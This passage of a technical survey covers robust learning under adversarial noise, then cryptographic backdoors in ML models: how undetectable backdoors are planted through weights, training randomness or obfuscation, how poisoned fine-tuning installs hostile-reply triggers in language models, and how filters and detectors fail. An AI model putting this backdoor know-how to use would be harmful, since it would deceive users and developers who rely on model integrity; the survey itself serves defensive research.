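Exhaustive search handles both kinds of noise. It tries every rule in the class and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The true rule disagrees with at most about an η fraction of the labels, so the chosen rule does too. In the worst case, all of the chosen rule's disagreements are on clean examples, and it also mislabels every clean example that the adversary removed. Given enough data, its error is therefore at most about 2η.

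No deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise. Suppose η is 5% and a single input makes up 10% of the data. The adversary flips the label on half of its copies, so the labels are evenly split and the learner can't tell which is correct. Any fixed answer might be wrong, giving an error of 10%. Answering with a coin toss reduces the error to 5%.

In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) showed that randomised hypotheses achieve an error of about η under nasty noise if the learner can rely on a fixed input distribution, and about 3η/2 if it cannot. Under malicious noise, randomisation halves the best possible error from η/(1−η) to η/(2(1−η)), or from about 5.3% to 2.6% at η = 5%.

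With unlimited computation, malicious and nasty noise therefore differ only by constant factors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares them for polynomial-time algorithms.

### When the input distribution is unknown

If a learner must work for every input distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. Suppose a fast algorithm has error at most ρ under malicious noise at rate η. Blanc and colleagues turn it into a fast algorithm with error at most about (1−η)ρ + η under nasty noise at the same rate. For ρ = 10% and η = 5%, the new bound is about 14.5%.

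The main argument treats the adversary's deletions and additions separately:

1. After the deletions, the remaining examples still have correct labels. Only the distribution of their inputs has changed.
2. The original algorithm works for every input distribution, including this one. It can also handle the additions, which are no worse than malicious noise. So its error on the remaining inputs is at most ρ.
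3. The deleted inputs make up an η fraction of the original distribution. Even if the hypothesis is wrong on all of them, the total error is at most (1−η)ρ + η.

This argument assumes that the adversary changes the distribution before sampling. A nasty adversary can adapt to the sample, so Blanc and colleagues collect a much larger training set and run the algorithm on a random subset, which the adversary cannot predict. The size of the larger set grows as n⁴, where n is the number of examples the original algorithm uses.

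### A class that separates the two kinds of noise

The argument fails if the learner works only for one fixed input distribution, because deletions can change that distribution. For this case, Blanc and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and assuming they exist is arguably the weakest assumption in cryptography.

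For any number r, there is a class of rules and a noise rate η such that, with uniformly random inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm learns the class with small error under malicious noise at rate η. Under nasty noise at rate η/r, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on this class, while random guessing would reach 50%.

The construction uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key. Without the key, no fast algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Each rule in the class has a secret codeword, a string of bits, and divides the inputs into two parts:

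- The key side consists of one block of inputs for each bit of the codeword. Every input in a block has that bit as its label, so clean data reveal the whole codeword.
- On the value side, the labels are outputs of the pseudorandom function, with a key computed from the codeword. A learner who knows the codeword can predict them, but other fast learners can only guess.

Both adversaries try to hide the codeword. A malicious adversary cannot remove most of the clean examples in a block, but can add about as many with the opposite label. The learner then sees many examples with each label, recognizes the tampering, and treats the block's bit as missing. A nasty adversary can relabel every example in the block, so the learner reads the wrong bit and sees no sign of tampering.

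The separation therefore needs a code that tolerates many missing bits but few flipped bits. Blanc and colleagues use codewords that are almost all 0s. The nasty adversary relabels the few blocks whose bit is 1, so the key side shows only 0s, whatever the codeword was.

Suppose the key side contains 2% of all inputs and 1% of the codeword's bits are 1s. The nasty adversary needs to change only 0.02% of the training examples. With a suitable code, a fast algorithm can narrow the codeword to a short list unless more than about 8% of its bits are missing. To stop the algorithm, a malicious adversary would have to corrupt about 0.16% of the examples, eight times as many as the nasty adversary.

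Under malicious noise, the learner works as follows:

1. Read one bit from each block, and mark the bit as missing if both labels are common.
2. Decode the result into a short list of possible codewords.
3. For each candidate, compute the key and predict all the labels. Return the rule that agrees best with the training data.

A codeword of mostly 0s can't be used directly as the key of a pseudorandom function, which is only secure if its key looks uniformly random. An extractor, a function that concentrates the randomness in its input, therefore combines the codeword with a short random seed to produce a nearly uniform key. The learner doesn't know the seed, but the seed's length is only of order log d for inputs of d bits, so the learner can try every possible seed in step 3.

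A learner with unlimited time can also defeat the nasty adversary by exhaustive search. It can try every codeword and seed until it finds the correct key, which is the only one that reproduces the labels on the value side.

In this construction, large ratios occur only at very low noise rates. If a fraction p of the codeword's bits are 1s, the ratio is about log₂(1/p) + 1.4. With the key side at 2%, a ratio of 20 means the nasty adversary changes only about one example in 20 million. The size of the key side also limits the damage, because a learner can label all of it 0 and be right on almost all of it. The parameters in the published proof put about half of all inputs on the key side, which would allow an accuracy of about 75%. Reducing the key side to 2% gives the stated 51%.

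The separation is consistent with the equivalence for unknown distributions. Some input distributions have no inputs on the key side, so no fast algorithm could learn the class under every distribution, even from clean data.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The malicious-noise learner in this construction treats contradictory labels as evidence of tampering. A simpler approach is to discard them. Blanc and colleagues define a learner as ignoring contradictory examples if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. Algorithms that use only correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs can work this way, because the two examples cancel out in the correlations.

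For these learners, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of about two. Blanc and colleagues show how to convert an efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. For example, a learner that tolerates 5% malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates 2.4% nasty noise.

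The proof shows that a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many corruptions. Suppose the nasty adversary would replace 100 examples. The malicious adversary uses 100 corruptions to contradict those examples, which makes the learner discard them, and another 100 to insert the replacements. After the learner discards all contradictions, the dataset is the same as under the nasty attack.

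Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist, using another class with a key side and a value side. A nasty adversary can make the key side useless by flipping half of its labels, while a malicious adversary has to add about one contradictory example for every clean one, which takes twice as many corruptions.

Blanc and colleagues call the class behind their large separation "artificial", and they leave open whether learning from contradictions helps for any natural class.

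### Halfspaces with adversarial labels

A halfspace, one of the oldest kinds of classifier in machine learning, labels all inputs on one side of a hyperplane 1 and all inputs on the other side 0. When the hyperplane passes through the origin, *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) shows that an existing fast algorithm also tolerates nasty noise at a near-optimal rate. The algorithm collects its data in several rounds, and the paper leaves open whether one batch is enough to achieve the same noise tolerance and sample size.

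Learning halfspaces has a statistical–computational gap even if the adversary can only change labels. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the labels are arbitrary. Let OPT be the error of the best halfspace on these labels. If an adversary has flipped an η fraction of the labels that a halfspace produced, OPT is at most η. The learner must find a hypothesis with error at most OPT + ρ.

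About d/ρ² samples contain enough information for this, but the fastest known algorithm takes time d^O(1/ρ²). It fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ρ² to the labels, minimising the average absolute error, and then compares the polynomial with a threshold. For d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, about a million samples would be enough in principle, but d^(1/ρ²) is 10⁴⁰⁰.

Polynomial-time algorithms can reach an error of C·OPT + ρ for some constant C above 1. They can therefore limit the error to order η, but it is hard to get close to the error of the best halfspace.

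*The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gives a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. These algorithms need either exponentially many queries or a query so precise that simulating it would take about d^Ω(1/ρ²) samples.

Stronger evidence comes from learning with errors, the problem of solving slightly wrong equations in modular arithmetic. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, derive a bound that applies to all algorithms. Their proof hides a secret direction in the labels:

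1. Cut the space into thin slices perpendicular to the secret direction, and label the slices alternately 0 and 1. The inputs remain exactly Gaussian.
2. If learning with errors is hard, no fast algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin tosses.
3. A halfspace perpendicular to the secret direction does slightly better than chance. On each side of its boundary, the nearest slice has the matching label, and the Gaussian density falls with distance, so the matching slices have slightly more probability in total. With slices of width 0.1, the best such halfspace has an error of about 48%.
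4. A learner with ρ = 0.01 would therefore reach an error of at most 49% on the sliced labels. On coin-toss labels, every hypothesis has an error of 50%. Checking the hypothesis on fresh data would distinguish the two cases.

Suppose that learning with errors takes nearly exponential time, as cryptographers widely believe. Diakonikolas and colleagues then prove that for ρ somewhat below 1/√log d, learning takes time at least

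d^Ω((1/(ρ√log d))^a)

for any constant a below 2, up to the point where exhaustive search becomes faster. This nearly matches the d^O(1/ρ²) of polynomial regression. The best earlier bound that applied to all algorithms was only d^Ω(log(1/ρ)), and it relied on a different assumption. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) derives a similar near-optimal bound from an assumption about lattice problems.

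The assumption that learning with errors is hard is a better basis for proving computational hardness for halfspaces than for covariance estimation. This is because no known polynomial-time algorithm learns halfspaces to error OPT + ρ when ρ shrinks this fast, however many samples it gets. Here OPT is the lowest error any halfspace achieves.

The 2023 proof relies on halfspaces whose boundaries need not pass through the origin. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to halfspaces whose boundaries do. It shows directly that the halfspace defined by the secret direction beats random guessing by enough for the proof to work. Diakonikolas and colleagues also adapt their own technique to fitting a single ReLU, the most common unit in modern neural networks.

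In the hard case, even the best halfspace disagrees with almost half of the labels, which is far from a typical poisoning attack. The theorem therefore does not show that reducing the error from C·η to η + ρ is hard when η is only a few per cent. It also does not apply when ρ stays fixed as d grows, because polynomial regression then takes polynomial time, though often with an exponent too large to be practical.

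### Nasty noise for natural classes

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) showed that low-degree polynomials can help against corrupted inputs as well as corrupted labels, contrary to what researchers widely believed. Polynomial regression relies on clean inputs, so the method first filters the training data. It removes points until low-degree polynomials no longer have much larger averages on the remaining data than on clean inputs. Regression on the filtered data then achieves an error of 2η + ρ under nasty noise.

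In September 2026, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced this error to η + ρ with a randomised hypothesis. Their method, which builds on an idea from Blanc's work, estimates for each candidate rule how much of the data an adversary would have had to corrupt if that rule were the true one. It then searches for a hypothesis whose error against each candidate is at most that candidate's estimate plus ρ. The estimate for the true rule is at most about η, so the hypothesis's error on clean data is at most about η + ρ.

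Blanc proved that such a hypothesis exists but gave no efficient way to find it. Klivans and colleagues build one over many rounds, filtering the data separately in each. Apart from a small initial loss, each filter removes at least as many corrupted points as clean ones. The learner needs a clean sample of unlabelled inputs for comparison.

The table gives their running times to reach an error of η + ρ under nasty noise. The exponents in the first three rows omit logarithmic factors.

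| Class of rules | Distribution of inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^O(1/ρ²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^O(log(k)/ρ²) |
| Monotone functions of d bits | Uniform bits | d^O(√d/ρ) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ρ)) |

For halfspaces, nasty noise thus takes about as long to handle as adversarial labels alone. Klivans and colleagues also conclude more generally that, with Gaussian or uniform inputs, if a statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn a natural class from adversarial labels, then the class is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise. The converted algorithm can be much slower, since a polynomial of degree ℓ in the original method leads to an exponent of order ℓ²/ρ⁴. For uniform bits, the conclusion also relies on a theorem that Klivans and colleagues have not verified,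 from OpenAI's 2026 release of mathematical papers.

The class that Blanc and colleagues constructed from one-way functions is consistent with this. The nasty adversary in their construction only flips labels, so fast algorithms cannot learn the class from adversarial labels either.

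## Cryptographic backdoors and what poisoned data can hide

The previous section showed how an adversary can use one-way functions to stop a learner from learning. An attacker can also use cryptography to hide a backdoor. A backdoored model is accurate on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choice when the input contains a trigger. Under assumptions like those behind encryption, some backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. The proofs of this, however, assume that the attacker controls the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can change only the training labels cannot get the same protection from detection.

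### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but the company could plant a backdoor and charge applicants to learn which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

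Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the resulting models from those of a particular honest training algorithm. There are two main versions, which differ in what the tester can see:

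- For black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.
- For white-box undetectability, the tester gets a complete description of the model, including every weight.

A backdoor is also non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the normally trained one unless its input contains a valid signature. An efficient tester cannot forge a signature, so the two models give the same output on every input the tester tries.

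A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check and could then block every input that passes it, even without being able to produce such an input. Further training might not remove the backdoor, because any neural network has an equivalent version of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

### Hiding a direction in the weights

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network. The first layer keeps its initial weights, with each unit's weight vector drawn from a standard Gaussian.

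The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data but draws the weight vectors from a different distribution. This distribution is closely related to the parallel pancakes described earlier, which hide a secret direction. Detecting the backdoor is therefore a kind of hidden-direction problem, with weight vectors in place of data points. An efficient detector would also solve worst-case lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

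The lattice-based problem gives the attacker more than the hidden-direction problems behind the gaps in robust estimation do. Unlike them, it should stay hard with any polynomial number of samples, so the extra weight vectors in a wider network would not help the defender. The evidence for its hardness also covers all efficient algorithms, not just restricted classes.

However, this backdoor is easy to copy. The trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to find the trigger and add it to other inputs.

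A second white-box theorem covers small networks with random ReLU units. It relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of distinguishing a standard Gaussian from one with extra variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. For suitable parameters, this hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture.

In both white-box constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore supply the training data, obtain a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on that data, and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers too, or that several servers could generate them jointly.

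The results also limit what robustness tests can achieve. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced models that no small change to an input could fool. If that algorithm had an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test could distinguish its models from backdoored ones in which every input has a small change that flips the answer.

### Obfuscated and pre-trained models

Random Fourier features are very different from the networks companies deploy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their rewritten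 versions apart.

If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The theorem compares obfuscated models with and without the backdoor, so it applies where developers routinely obfuscate their models, for example to protect trade secrets. A client could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models, assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

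Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study ordinary, already trained image classifiers. Nobody knows the distribution of weights in honestly trained models of this kind, so it is unclear what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from. They create a reference model by adding Gaussian noise to some of the trained weights, keeping the noise small enough to leave almost all predictions unchanged. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus an extra component along secret sparse directions. Distinguishing it from the reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

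This guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one. Under it, a detector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider, but without a specified rate. Cryptography requires the advantage to shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three architectures and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture. On a set of traffic signs, it worked on 61% to 75%. They also ran three existing detectors on the backdoored models and the noisy clean ones. The detectors flagged the two kinds of model at rates that differed by only 0.12 on average, where a difference of 1 would mean perfect detection.

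Training the backdoored models further on a small amount of clean data reduced the trigger's success on traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9% for one architecture. For the other two architectures, the trigger still worked on at least 99% of CIFAR-10 images after this training.

The experiments also suggest two simple defences that the theorem does not exclude:

- A defender could reject any model whose weights seem to contain added noise. This would also reject harmless noisy models, which Choudhary and colleagues count as an error, but a model repository might accept that cost.
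- A defender who knows how accurate the clean model was could measure accuracy. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the noisy clean model was right on 86.8% of images and the backdoored one on only 78.3%. This test would not work well for the vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 percentage points.

The table compares the five constructions.

| Construction | Attacker controls | Defender sees | Hardness assumption |
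|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, any model (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The model itself | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Training randomness | All weights | Worst-case lattice problems |
| Random ReLU networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Training randomness | All weights | Sparse PCA |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The model itself | All weights, after obfuscation | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions |
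| Pre-trained image classifiers (Choudhary and colleagues) | The weights | All weights | Sparse PCA |

None of these attackers uses poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues even suggest that poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can often find the traces it leaves.

### Installing a backdoor through labels means learning it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) argues that the labels of poisoned data cannot carry a cryptographic backdoor. The backdoor verifier V is the function that decides whether an input is a trigger. If V accepts many different triggers, blocking them one at a time is hopeless, and the defender needs to recover V. The attacker therefore wants a V that is easy to install but that no efficient defender can recover.

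Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, uses V to sort them into triggers and non-triggers, and pairs the triggers with a malicious response. The attacker may choose the distribution, but must later use the backdoor on inputs from the same one. Everything else about the training procedure is public and does not depend on V. The argument is short:

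1. Suppose that training on m labelled inputs produces a model that gives the malicious response to nearly all triggers and to almost nothing else.
2. Anyone can then predict V on a new input by checking whether the model gives the malicious response. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm that learns V from m labelled examples.
3. A defender who has m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recover V equally well.
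4. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from labelled examples, no efficient training procedure can install it in this way.

For example, suppose the backdoored model misses 4% of triggers and wrongly responds to 2% of other inputs. If half of the inputs are triggers, the attacker's model is a classifier for V with 3% error. A defender with as many labelled examples can expect the same error.

This holds even if the trigger must contain a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the key is in the system prompt, a defender with full access to the deployed model can read it. Otherwise, the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the argument above applies. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem because their attacker can write a signature check directly into the model, so the model doesn't have to learn it from examples.

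The proof is a reduction, like those in earlier sections. It needs no new assumption and applies to any efficient training procedure, including gradient descent on a neural network of any size.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to answer whether an input was a trigger.

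In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The verifier multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and accepted the list if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Kaneko compared two kinds of secret:

- In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0. The verifier therefore only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512.
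- In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them is a form of learning with rounding, a close relative of learning with errors.

The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Verifier | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
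| Dense | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the dense version, the attacker's models memorised most of the labels but could not recognise new triggers. With the sparse verifier, the attacker and defender improved together. With 1,000 triggers, the attacker reached 68% to 83% and the defender 67% to 79%.

With only 16 numbers, this experiment is far too small to test cryptographic hardness. Kaneko argues that the dense rule is hard for gradient-based training for the same reason it is hard for statistical query algorithms, which is that the possible rules are almost uncorrelated with one another. Another kind of algorithm might learn the rule from the same data, but an attacker would normally use fine-tuning.

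In the second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Some non-triggers contained up to k − 1 of the strings. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error, trying sample sizes that increased roughly threefold at each step. For every k, the median requirements of attacker and defender were equal or one step apart. The attacker never needed more examples than the defender, who was training the model for a slightly different task.

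Kaneko then removed the defender's access to correct labels. The defender instead used Piccolo, an existing tool that searches for strings likely to trigger a model, and labelled inputs by whether the backdoored model gave the hostile reply. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the hostile reply as its target, which a real defender might not know.

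A third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's were 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' designers intended these triggers to evade particular detectors, but the triggers were no harder to recover than to install.

### What the argument leaves open

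In Kaneko's setting, the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. If one input in a billion is a trigger, ordinary usage logs may contain none. Investigators might collect some after an attack, or testers might find them by trying to provoke bad behaviour. An attacker can make both difficult by choosing rare or unusual triggers.

Labels identifying the poisoned points would also remove the gaps in robust estimation. In the earlier example with three matched moments, 10% of the data are poisoned points, with variance 5.5 along the hidden direction and 1 in every other direction. In 1,000 dimensions, if 1,000 of these points were labeled, the top eigenvector of their sample covariance would typically have an overlap of about 0.9 with the hidden direction. Without labels, the spectral method needs on the order of a million samples.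 A filter has no labels, because its task is to find out which points are poisoned. Kaneko's result therefore does not show that a filter can find the poison efficiently.

Recovering a verifier is also a different task from detecting that a model has one. A defender with labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. A detector might establish that a backdoor exists without showing which inputs activate it.

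The theorem also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Such inputs could carry information about the key that the labels do not, and their distribution would differ from the one on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic hardness in this way, but the theorem does not rule one out. It also does not apply to attackers who alter the weights or the training randomness, or to models that send the trigger check to an outside server.

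### Defending without finding the backdoor

A defender who can recognise triggers as they arrive may not need to recover the verifier. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can do this whenever the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. The defender labels random inputs using the suspect model, trains a new model on them, and flags any incoming input on which the two models disagree. Because triggers are rare, the new model is unlikely to learn the backdoor. If one input in a million is a trigger, a training set of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of containing one.

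Efficient learnability is sufficient for this defence, but some classes that are not efficiently learnable can also be defended. Kaneko notes that Christiano and colleagues also use indistinguishability obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence works in general if the attacker can choose any function computed by a polynomial-size circuit. That attacker again specifies the function directly instead of influencing it through labels.

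Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without detecting the backdoor or its triggers. They compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and is harmless if there are none. Their methods replace the suspect model's answers with answers that are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The new answers must be accurate on average but can be wrong on some inputs.

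One method works when the inputs are uniformly random lists of signs and the true labels are close to a combination of a few parities (products of some of the signs), as they are for a small decision tree. If the tree has depth 3 and its labels are +1 and −1, every parity in the combination has a coefficient of at least 1/4 in absolute value. If the attacker's model disagrees with the tree on 5% of inputs, each coefficient changes by at most 0.1. Coefficients that should be zero therefore stay below 1/8 in absolute value and the others stay above it, so the attacker cannot hide a real parity or add a false one.

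The defender can quickly find the large coefficients by querying the model, then estimate their values from clean labelled data. The result no longer depends on which 5% of the answers the attacker corrupted. For trees whose depth grows like log d, where d is the number of inputs, this takes polynomial time. The best known methods for learning such trees from random examples take longer. However, for these trees the theorem requires the suspect model's error to be of order 1/d², or about one in a million for d = 1,000.

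A second method corrects one answer at a time when the true labels are close to a linear function:

1. Choose two random points on a line through the input of interest, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all allowed inputs.
2. Ask the suspect model for its outputs at both points, and extend the straight line through them to the input of interest.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

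Querying the model at random points rarely hits corrupted inputs, even if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers at and around the input of interest. Averaging the model's outputs near that input, a defence that the 2022 paper on planting backdoors analyses, lacks this advantage because an attacker who knows how far the averaging reaches can corrupt a larger region.

The number of queries does not grow with d, and the method needs no labelled data. However, extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of order d. In 100 dimensions, the method is guaranteed to give an answer within 0.1 only if the suspect model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. For polynomials of degree 3, the magnification is of order 10⁹.

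The security of both methods depends on the true relationship between inputs and labels, not on who built the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every data distribution, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work for real models. They assume that the attacker controls the model but not the source of the data. A defender with clean labelled examples can easily measure a suspect model's accuracy, and the method for parities needs such examples to estimate the coefficients. However, someone whose only dataset may be poisoned has no examples they know are clean.

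## Experiments with poison filters

A filter usually has to work on a dataset that may be poisoned, without any examples known to be clean. Since 2018, researchers have tested filters in this situation by adding poison to standard datasets and counting how much of it each filter removes. Some filters miss nearly all of it. These failures alone do not show that the poison is computationally hard to find, because filters also fail for other reasons.

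### Why a filter can fail

A filter's failure can have three causes:

- Statistical: the data contain too little information, so even exhaustive search would fail.
- Computational: exhaustive search would find the poison, but no polynomial-time algorithm would.
- Weak method: another fast algorithm would find the poison in the same data.

The earlier example with three matched moments can produce all three, depending on the number of samples. The table shows what happens in 1,000 dimensions.

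| Samples | Filter based on variance | Spectral method based on fourth moments | Exhaustive search | Why the variance filter fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Fails | Fails | Unreliable | Statistical |
| 100,000 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Computational, if the hardness conjecture holds |
| 10 million | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Weak method |

The variance filter fails in every row because this poison leaves the variance at 1 in every direction. Someone who tested only that filter could not tell which cause applied. An experimenter can narrow it down in three steps:

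1. Run other fast filters on the same data. If one succeeds, the first filter was a weak method.
2. If they all fail, run an exhaustive search on the poisoned data and on clean data of the same size. If the poisoned data look no more suspicious than the clean data, the failure is statistical.
3. If the exhaustive search succeeds, look for a lower bound or a reduction that covers this kind of poison. Experiments can only test algorithms that someone has already written.

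The comparison with clean data is necessary because a search over many directions finds apparent patterns in any dataset. With 5,125 points in 4,096 dimensions, for example, some hyperplane separates almost any 125 of the points from the rest. Finding a direction that separates the known poison from the clean data therefore does not show that a search could have found the poison.

### Spectral signatures

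*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applies the idea of the spectral filter to backdoors in image classifiers. The experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to images from one class, such as planes, and labels them as another, such as birds.

The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and records its internal features for every image. Within each class, the filter removes the images whose features lie furthest out in the direction of largest variance. It removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender expects to be poisoned. The defender then retrains the network on the remaining images.

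Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The filter removed all of them in 9 of the 16 main experiments. It stopped the attack even in the worst case, when it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. The mark then worked on only 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The same filter failed when it was applied to the pixels instead of the network's features. The pixels contain all the information in the features, and training the network is fast, so the failure was due to a weak method. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the mark because the mark is so useful for predicting the label.

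The filter provably works if the average features of the poisoned and clean images are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At ε = 5%, this distance is about 11σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an attacker can try to violate it by keeping the two averages close.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that look correctly labelled and show no visible mark. The experimenters made detection easier by running the filter only on the class that contained the 100 poisoned images, and it flagged 15% of the images in that class. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair. Flagging 15% of the images at random would have found about 15.

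The poisoned images were therefore less extreme than typical clean images along the direction the filter chose. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images. The failure would be statistical if no feature separated them, but testing one direction cannot show that no feature does.

### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, tested the method described earlier that filters the gradients of individual training examples. Their experiments used an adversary who only adds points:

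- On a set of Enron emails with 1% corruption, a spam classifier trained with Sever had a test error of 7.4%. Other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%, and the error without corruption was 3%.
- On a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, the mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 without corruption.

These results do not show why some of the damage remained. Sever's guarantee assumes only that the clean gradients have bounded variance. Under that assumption, an error of order √ε is unavoidable, so the remaining error could be statistical. To attribute it to limited computation, one would need to know how well a defender with unlimited computation could do on the same emails.

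Tran and colleagues report that robust optimisation methods, of which they cite Sever as an example, did not reliably detect their backdoor poison. Those methods target attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely affects. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poison designed to evade a filter can get past it.

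### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed, also on CIFAR-10, how much a better fast filter can improve on the 2018 spectral signatures filter. The 2018 filter removed the backdoor when an attacker changed one pixel in 500 training images. With only 250 poisoned images, the backdoor still worked on 88% of test images after filtering, compared with 89% without a filter. With 125, filtering raised the attack's success rate from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones.

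The 2018 filter examines the direction in which the features vary most, so it misses poison that shows up in a direction with less variance. Suppose the clean features have variance 25 in one direction and 1 in another, and 125 of 5,125 images are poisoned, with features 5 units from the clean average in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 1.6, but the filter still examines the first.

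SPECTRE whitens the features, rescaling them so that the clean data have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variance of 1.6 would then stand out against 1. The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned data with a robust estimator. It then scores the images using several high-variance directions at once.

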